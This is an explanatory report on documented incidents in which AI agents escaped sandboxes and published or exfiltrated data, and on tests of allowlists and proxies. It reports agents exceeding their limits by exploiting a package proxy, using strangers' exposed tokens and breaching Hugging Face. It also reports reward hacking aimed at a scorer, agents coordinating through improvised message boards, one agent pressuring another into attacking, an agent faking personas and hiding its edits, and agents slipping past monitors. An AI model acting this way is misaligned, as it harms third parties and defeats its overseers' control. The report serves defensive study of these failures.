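On May 26, agents reached the internet by two routes. In one, they used a vulnerability in Artifactory to make the server send requests on their behalf. They found this route partly through information on the message board. Unlike the notes, it depended on a software flaw, which JFrog or OpenAI could fix.

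Agents in an unrelated research project used the other route, through WebCache. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and used one to write a file to a Hugging Face repository, the earliest confirmed case of these agents writing to an outside platform. They also set up a small program on Hugging Face's servers that relayed further requests. OpenAI's report mentions no vulnerability in WebCache, and the company has found no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion.

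The WebCache episode is closer to the situation of a coding agent behind an allowlist than anything that happened in July. An approved service passed write requests to a popular developer platform, and the agents had no account there, so they used other people's accounts. Keeping credentials out of a sandbox therefore protects less when the agent can search the public web for exposed ones.

### Warnings that did not stop the runs

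Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Training and testing continued. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator access to Artifactory through another vulnerability.

The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a base for reaching other systems. On-call staff still decided to let the run continue. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) lists this decision among several missed warnings.

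By late on July 4, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. Responders who investigated on July 5 found an unauthorized administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

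The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. Other employees had seen it in May and June. If the leaders had known, they might have asked how else the agents could leave messages, instead of treating the takeover mainly as a flaw in one server.

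### The second message board

Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again by making the rebuilt server send requests for them. Later that day they started a new message board, using a storage channel that remained open after the shared credential was removed. Wijk and colleagues found that posting to the board required only the permissions needed to install packages. As they understand it, JFrog did not design Artifactory to keep its users from communicating.

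The main board began when an agent posted a request for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. This is weak evidence of restraint, because many may never have found it. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

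The agents found one another without prior arrangement, when those that were stuck looked for a way out through the same server and came across each other's traces there. They often understood very short messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The board was also fast for an improvised channel. Judging by the samples Wijk and colleagues published, the files alone probably came to more than 100 megabytes over about five days. That is roughly 2,000 bits per second, 20 times the rate the Orange Book described as high. The agents shared this capacity and used it inside OpenAI's network, but this rate shows that a storage channel made of short entries can carry a lot of data when hundreds of agents use it.

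### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 9, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through Artifactory. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, which gave them more convenient internet access. They also used a publicly available credential they had found to begin storing files in a stranger's account on a software-storage platform that OpenAI does not name.

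On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on those servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

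Early on July 12, many of the agents abruptly stopped, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 19, an alert inside OpenAI's network revealed that agents were misusing Artifactory accounts there. The agents gained administrator access to part of the research infrastructure that day.

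On July 20, nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored externally. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI then stopped ExploitGym from running, initially blocked all outbound access from its research sandboxes, and cut them off from Artifactory.

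### What the agents put in public

Once outside, the agents used public services much as the supply-chain worms had. Compromised Hugging Face servers sent their results to a public dataset, where other agents collected them. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive of private test material and uploaded it to a public dataset. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Agents also returned results through public text-sharing sites and webhooks.

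Most of the data that OpenAI describes belonged to Hugging Face and its users, but at least one of OpenAI's own secrets was also exfiltrated. This was a signing key that agents used to create administrator credentials for Artifactory. OpenAI does not mention any transfer of model weights in its account.

The table separates the agents' steps, because a fix for one of them may do nothing about the others.

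| Step | What the agents used | Did it depend on a software flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes in May | Artifactory, with a credential from OpenAI | No |
| Leaving notes in July | Artifactory, with no credential | No |
| Reaching the internet through Artifactory | The server's own connection | Yes |
| Writing to Hugging Face in May | WebCache and strangers' exposed tokens | OpenAI reports none |
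| Placing data in public repositories in July | Outside connections and other people's credentials | Yes to get out, but not for an ordinary upload |

Fixing every flaw in Artifactory would have closed the agents' main route to the internet in July, but it would not have stopped them from leaving each other notes and might not have prevented the May upload through WebCache.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

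OpenAI traces much of the behavior to tasks that the agents could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible but very hard. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is more than the share that OpenAI's models never solved. This may be because models reached some correct answers by unintended routes, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer.

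The agents in May were also stuck, one because it lacked access to Google Drive and another because it lacked a file. Ordinary coding agents are likely to face similar situations, because broken links and missing dependencies are common in software projects. An agent that keeps working on a blocked task may start to examine whatever services it can still reach.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the July events as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. It ran with far more computing effort than customers can buy, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5 percent of the agents in the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, so the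 behavior was not unique to the research model.

The company also blames reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. In some training tasks, agents probed or exploited the systems around them and earned a reward for the result, which reinforced the behavior. Both this kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

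OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from its Codex coding agent cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. This suggests that the same models would behave much better in a commercial product. But even a hundredth of the original rate could matter across tens of thousands of agents, since one agent was enough to start the main board. The experiments measured attacks on infrastructure, which are more drastic than leaving a note on a permitted server.

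The intrusion may well have been an outlier, but the communication between agents seems less unusual. The first notes came from tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found other rare cases of agents improvising ways to collaborate. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had shown a general tendency to improvise message boards since at least May.

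### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report says the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer unless they had obtained it in the intended way.

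*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a statement from METR and Redwood Research making the same point. OpenAI's summary also describes the agents' concern about the scorer, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The agents had guessed wrong about the scorer, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The researchers did not check these labels in detail and think the two motives often overlapped.

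The difference matters to an operator because an agent trying only to get the answer might have stopped once it had one, but these agents kept going for days. On either account, they broke out mainly to bring information in. They sent data out to help them do that, using public repositories to store and share files.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. None tried to alert a person, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

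Messages from other agents could also overcome an agent's hesitation. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another then posted an approval with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. This worked much like prompt injection, except that the text came from another misaligned agent instead of an outside attacker. Agents can therefore spread misaligned behavior through a shared service, as well as move data through it.

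### Limits of the evidence

The independent investigation was unusually deep for an incident inside an AI company, but OpenAI controlled its scope. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site. The period they officially investigated ran from June 26 to July 13, which excludes the May events, the July 19 activity inside OpenAI's network and the company's response. OpenAI's own account is the main source for those, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

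The investigators could not query the research model that drove the incident and relied on OpenAI for the data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text indicates. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running that model had joined the attack. They found that it made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no case of it lying but are not confident that they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are more dependable than the findings about motive because they rest largely on searches of stored records, though the estimate of 700 attackers also depends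 on the model's classifications.

Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the prompt made clear that agents should use only the intended vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach. The agents were therefore acting against an explicit instruction, although the test required them to attack software.

### What the case implies for allowlists

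OpenAI's block on direct connections worked when an agent tested it on July 9. The weak point was a server that the agents were allowed to use and that could make connections they could not. OpenAI calls such routes "transitive paths", and Lampson's transitivity rule already covered them in principle.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic isolation failure because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. This describes the architecture fairly but leaves out what the agents did. Companies have long run package proxies for programs that only download packages. An agent that gets stuck may study the proxy for days, find flaws unknown to the proxy's maker, and tell hundreds of other agents about them.

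The case partly supports allowlists. The agents used Artifactory to reach a public bug tracker, a web relay and other sites that a package server has no need to contact. A separate firewall enforcing an allowlist on Artifactory's outbound connections would probably have blocked many of those requests, even after agents took over the server. OpenAI has since added independent firewalls and restricted destinations across its research network. An allowlist would have been less useful if it included a platform that accepts uploads, as the WebCache episode shows.

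Operators cannot use the incident to estimate how often a coding agent would do this in ordinary work, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack software, removed safeguards and given many of them tasks they could not finish. No agent is known to have sent a user's private code to a person outside the company. The agents were pursuing better test scores, and the recipients were mostly other agents.

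The records also show that monitoring can fail even when the traffic is easy to see. Artifactory's storage held about 20 million entries from the second board and related activity. Wijk and colleagues inspected these entries and found that, apart from the messages, less than 5 percent looked like normal package use. The messages were mostly readable text, and the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. An inspector would not have needed statistical tests for detecting covert channels.

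OpenAI also recorded the agents' written reasoning, but its automated monitors were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if staff were willing to stop the run, and on June 27 they had let it continue.

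## Other cases of agents publishing or connecting without permission

The package-proxy incident combined a hacking test, tasks nobody had solved and hundreds of agents communicating with one another. Agents have published material or connected to outside systems without permission in other settings, including routine work for a colleague.

### Pull request 287

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a better way of lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which were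 to submit them as a pull request on GitHub.

The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but after an hour this model found a vulnerability in the sandbox and opened pull request 287 in the contest's public repository. If an allowlist had included github.com, the model would not have needed the vulnerability, provided it also had an account to post from. OpenAI does not say whose account the model used or how staff noticed the pull request.

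OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, and the last needed 2,890 steps. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude had read what OpenAI's model published and built on it. Closing the request could not stop people and programs that already had the idea from using it, and neither could deleting it.

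The leak seems to have done little harm, but it suggests how an agent without an accomplice could find a reader, which the supply-chain attacks did not show. This agent posted where people were already looking for that kind of material. A search of the upload for passwords or keys would have found nothing wrong, because the model leaked its own research result.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which may be why the model didn't follow the Slack rule. Forgetting doesn't explain the escape, though, because the sandbox was still blocking the model when it looked for a way around it. The same model also defeated a credential scanner during another task. OpenAI paused internal access after such incidents and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. It reported, without giving figures, that the new safeguards caught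 considerably more misbehavior in replays of earlier failures and that what they missed was minor.

### A public gist and an unrequested announcement

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic employee asked an early version of the model to prepare some code-related material, and the model posted it as a public GitHub gist against the employee's intent. Anthropic mentions no barrier that the model had to get past, and doesn't say how anyone noticed, how long the gist stayed up or whether outsiders read it. The incident looks like carelessness, and it happened on a service that many allowlists permit.

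In a separate test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The system was supposed to reach only a small number of predetermined services, but the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher.

Up to that point the model had done what the user asked. It then posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites, which nobody had requested. Anthropic interprets this as an effort to demonstrate success, although few people would be likely to see the posts there. Because the user ordered the escape, it is evidence of the model's ability, while the posts are better evidence of what the model might do unprompted. Anthropic does not say whether it could remove the posts.

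In other sessions, early versions obtained credentials for messaging services and source control that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. A misaligned agent could use such credentials to upload data.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for cases where Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. Each occurred during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

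According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but the environment had an open connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". These incidents therefore show what agents did when a connection was left open by mistake, rather than an agent defeating an allowlist.

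The most serious case involving a package registry was that of Claude Mythos 5. The model read that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package, found that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Getting the package onto PyPI took up most of a session that lasted at least ten hours. The model looked for a phone number to register an email address, and for money to pay for the number, before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

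Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new releases. One system leaked its company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but the credentials had already leaked.

Mythos 5 had no PyPI account, and the registration checks slowed it considerably but did not stop it from getting one. An operator who allows access to a public registry therefore can't assume that an agent is unable to publish there just because the sandbox contains no publishing token.

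In the second incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Across four separate runs, it extracted credentials and several hundred rows of production data, and in at least one run it also deleted a user's account. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real, but this may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

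In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January and read one person's private information. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it tried to give up seven more times.

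A working way to quit might have prevented some of this. In replays, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Nobody noticed any of the four incidents as they happened. Two of the three organizations in the first report had not detected the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months.

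### Did the models know the internet was real?

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that defense. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

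Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. In replays, stronger hints that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did. Telling the model directly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload instead.

A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model 90 percent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when given three turns earlier. Together with OpenAI's finding about long runs, this suggests that an instruction at the start of a session may have little effect hours later.

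The false claim in the original prompts that there was no internet access probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". It also admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

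### Agents on the open internet in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in late July 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately open and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

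One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had built their message boards on an internal package server, but these agents found each other on a public code host that most coding allowlists include. Agents in separate sandboxes could do the same if both can read GitHub and one can write to it.

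AISI's security team noticed the behavior on July 28, about three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, and GitHub helped remove what the agents had left behind. The Tor traffic triggered the alert, not the GitHub activity, so similar monitoring could miss an agent in a sandbox where GitHub traffic is routine.

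### Alibaba's ROME

An earlier case occurred during the training of ROME, an agent model that Alibaba built for coding and other multi-step work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. The servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

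The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. The violations recurred across several runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible. Network monitoring caught the behavior, but the firewall alone could not identify an agent as the cause.

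In one instance, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could have let someone there control the server remotely. It also used Alibaba's processors for mining. The task prompts did not ask for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks did not require them. The paper does not identify who was at the other end of the tunnel or report that any data passed through it. A strict allowlist would probably have blocked the tunnel and the mining traffic, since neither needs a code host or package registry.

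### Motives and concealment

| Case | Limit on the agent | Likely motive | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request 287 | Sandbox without outside access | Following the contest's instructions over OpenAI's | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview gist | None reported | Carelessness | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview's posts after its escape | Access to a few services | Demonstrating success | The model's email revealed the escape |
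| Anthropic's four evaluation incidents | Intended isolation, left open by mistake | Finishing the task | Later review of transcripts |
| AISI's exercise | Internet deliberately open | Finishing the task | Alert about Tor traffic |
| ROME | Sandbox, not described in detail | Unclear, possibly acquiring resources | Cloud firewall |

ROME is the only case that looks like an agent acquiring resources for their own sake. Its motive is still uncertain, because the paper calls the behavior a side effect of training and quotes none of the agent's reasoning. Mythos 5 also looked for cryptocurrency, but only to pay for the phone number it thought its task required.

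None of these cases shows an agent secretly sending its developer's data to an outsider to work against the developer. The closest examples of concealment from a developer come from early versions of Mythos Preview, which in rare cases hid rule violations. One kept its unauthorized edits out of a project's change history. None of the examples of such concealment that Anthropic describes involved sending data out. The AISI agent deceived outsiders, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four evaluation incidents.

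In replays of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic told it that operators would not read them, and in 13 percent otherwise, which is one small sign of reticence. A well-hidden leak would also not appear in the public record, so the lack of a known case is only modest evidence that none has occurred.

### How often it happens

Companies chose which of these incidents to publish and on what terms. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR much wider access to investigate the evaluation incidents. OpenAI and Alibaba published examples without saying how many similar ones they had found.

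The reported rates vary widely. Anthropic's first review found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which covered many kinds of work besides hacking tests, and found no further case as severe as the four it already knew about. At AISI the figure was 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, and for Mythos 5 alone it was 9 of 43. Much of the gap is probably because every AISI agent had an open connection, while most of Anthropic's runs probably did not.

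Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all involving early versions. It does not give the total number of sessions, so the incident rate can't be calculated. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

Ordinary coding work is harder to measure, but Anthropic has simulated some of it by giving models software and data-engineering tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60 percent of runs, the later Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates apply only to tasks like these, and Anthropic does not know how often agents face them in real use.

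## Tests of allowlists and of stricter outbound controls

The incidents show that agents can get data out through allowed services, but not how often a particular control would have stopped them. Three evaluations from 2026 come closer to measuring this because they repeated the same attacks or tasks under several configurations. Two used scripted attacks, which test whether a control blocks an attack but not whether an agent would look for a way around it. The third measured how much useful work the restrictions prevented.

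### Scripted attacks on an allowlist

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, compared a new confinement system for coding agents, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), with simpler defenses. Many escapes from agent sandboxes happen because a check approves a name, such as a file path, and a later step acts on whatever that name leads to, which may be something else. In ZTAC, the agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate program called a broker. The broker identifies the file, program or server a request would actually affect, permits or refuses the request, and checks again when it carries the request out.

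Commey wrote 74 attacks in which the attacker already has complete control of the agent. He judged each by its effect, such as whether a planted secret appeared in a server's log. With no defense, all 74 succeeded. An allowlist of commands, file paths and hosts, similar to those in commercial agents, stopped 8. Adding a sandbox around the commands the agent runs raised that to 18. ZTAC blocked 58, held 14 for a person to review, and failed to stop 2.

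| Type of attack | Number | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
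| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The totals are weak evidence about domain filtering because only nine attacks concerned the network. Eleven others tested request signing and approvals, which the simpler configurations did not have. Most of the nine network attacks involved a host on the allowlist, and the allowlist stopped only one of the nine. This confirms that a host list does little against attacks involving allowed hosts, but it doesn't show how many real leaks a list would stop.

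Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret to an allowed destination in a form that ZTAC's scanner did not recognize. Commey had declared such leaks out of scope and included them to show the limits of ZTAC's guarantee. ZTAC approves a server and port, so it cannot distinguish between accounts on the same server. Claude Cowork had the same weakness.

The 14 attacks held for review count as contained only if the reviewer refuses them. In the test, nobody answered the review requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were presumably harmless, but a tired reviewer could well approve some of the 14 attacks.

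ZTAC also blocked some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations and four of seven longer workflows, while the simpler configurations completed all of them. It failed on jobs that start other programs or set up a separate Python environment, both common in software development. Commey tested one small project, and ZTAC does not let git fetch or push over the network, so the results do not show how well an agent could work with a code host.

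### Attacks through permitted domains

In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) tested a system that gives each agent a private copy of the project and sends its network requests through a proxy that holds the credentials. A person approves the agent's changes before they reach the real project, unless the operator has granted approval in advance for a limited time.

None of Zhao's 80 attacks succeeded against Aegis OS. A command sandbox modeled on those in Claude Code and Codex failed to stop 68 of them with network access and 48 without it. The difference of 20 is the number of attacks that tried to send secrets out over the network. Turning off the network therefore stopped those attacks as well as Aegis OS did, but it also prevented the agent from installing dependencies.

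Ten of the 20 attempts went to unapproved domains, which an ordinary allowlist would also have blocked. The other ten used permitted domains, and Aegis OS refused them all. When Zhao switched off the component that limits where each credential can go and scans outgoing content, all ten succeeded. This is fairly direct evidence that stricter controls can stop leaks that a domain allowlist misses, but it does not show how much each control contributed, because Zhao disabled them all together.

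Zhao also wrote the attacks to exercise particular defenses, and says the results show that the mechanisms work as specified but don't rule out a bypass. An earlier Linux version of the test produced good results because a configuration error hid the agent's workspace, so some attacks failed without testing the defense. Zhao fixed the error and disclosed it.

### The cost of a 205-domain list

*Permission Denied* measured how restrictions affect ordinary tasks. The researchers ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times per task under each of three policies. The baseline policy gave agents administrator rights and an open network. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and restricted privileges further. The researchers adapted the domain list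 from the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions and deliberately did not add domains that the tasks needed.

Under the strictest policy, every agent's task completion rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by between 16 and 167 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest increase in cost.

The allowlist probably accounts for only a small part of the drop in success. Seven tasks had no solution that complied with the strictest policy. On the other 82, average success was 72.5 percent at baseline, 66.9 percent without administrator rights and 65.1 percent under the strictest policy. About three quarters of the drop therefore occurred without any network limits. The remaining 1.8 points are the combined effect of the allowlist, the read-only files and the extra privilege limits.

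The benchmark's own solutions used 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the allowlist. Blocking those domains made only one task impossible by itself, because agents could usually get equivalent software from a permitted host.

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent. The researchers read 200 runs of two tasks and found that agents nearly always built a workaround, such as compiling tools from source or finding substitute data. These workarounds roughly tripled the median cost of a run.

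Such persistence makes blocked requests a poor sign of misalignment. Of 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest policy, 500 included at least one blocked network request, and those runs averaged 10.5 blocked requests each. An operator who investigated every run with a blocked request would have to examine about a quarter of all runs, and most of those would probably be ordinary work. The study measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but did not measure how well they protect data.

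### Read-only mirrors

A read-only mirror is an internal copy of a package registry that lets agents download packages but not upload anything. This prevents agents from publishing data of any size to the registry, whatever their motive. For example, an agent could not open an account and upload a package, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's evaluation. But the mirror does not restrict access to the code host, and agents cannot use packages that nobody has copied to it yet. If the mirror fetches missing packages on request, it needs its own internet connection and may become a transitive path to the internet.

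OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to make a shared server read-only. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July 2026, it also restricted the types of requests agents could send. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but agents got out by another route less than two days later and soon began leaving each other messages again.

The rules in OpenAI's stricter redesign prohibit high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached content. OpenAI must approve live page fetching for other research workloads case by case. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can reach.

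This should remove most ways of uploading data from high-risk workloads. It would also prevent a coding agent from pushing to a public code host, which ordinary development often requires, though OpenAI's tests do not. OpenAI says that even if agents took over an entire cluster, they should find "minimal, if any, paths outward". Its report describes this as the intended effect and gives no test results.

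### Limits on request type and path

A proxy that decrypts traffic can permit some requests to a domain and refuse others. OpenShell, an open-source agent sandbox from NVIDIA, has a setting that permits only read requests to GitHub's API. Path rules can be more specific. Zhao describes one that lets the proxy use a GitHub token only for one organization's repositories and a basic account lookup, so the agent cannot use the token to create a gist.

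Restricting where an agent can write works against leaks of any size, because it leaves fewer places to send the data. It would stop a careless agent from posting a gist and a hijacked one from creating a public repository. A read-only setting also stops the agent from opening pull requests, so most coding jobs need path rules that permit some writes. Someone must update those rules as projects and services change.

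Limiting request types works only if the permitted requests cannot store or forward data. After OpenAI restricted request types on its package server, the server still accepted requests that stored information, and agents used them to build their second message board. An operator therefore has to test what the server does with each permitted request type, because the type's name may be misleading.

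The default settings can also leave the limits inactive. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, as of April 2026 OpenShell logged requests that broke these rules but still forwarded them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to check that the rules fit normal work, then switching to blocking. OpenShell inspects requests to a destination only if the operator specifies a protocol for it. The example for Python's package registry in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* omits the protocol, so an operator who copies it limits destinations and programs but not request types.

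Four of Zhao's attacks through permitted domains used a forbidden path or request type, and the proxy refused all four. The test was small and was run by the system's developer. NVIDIA's pages describe the controls but report no measurements of them.

### Credentials held by a proxy

Aegis OS gives the agent a placeholder for each credential, much as Claude Code's masking option does. The Aegis OS proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token only if the destination, request type and path all match that token's rules. OpenShell similarly keeps the key to the language model outside the sandbox.

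This protects credentials from careless, hijacked and misaligned agents. It interferes little with ordinary work, since most programs need to use a token but not read it. Some programs that manage their own logins may need changes.

Substituting the company's token does not stop the agent from using someone else's. The Cowork attacker supplied a key, and OpenAI's agents found strangers' tokens on the web. To keep data in one account, the proxy must also reject every credential except the approved one, as Anthropic's proxy now does for requests to Anthropic's servers. Even then, the agent may be able to publish data through the approved account, as the s1ngularity attack did through victims' own accounts.

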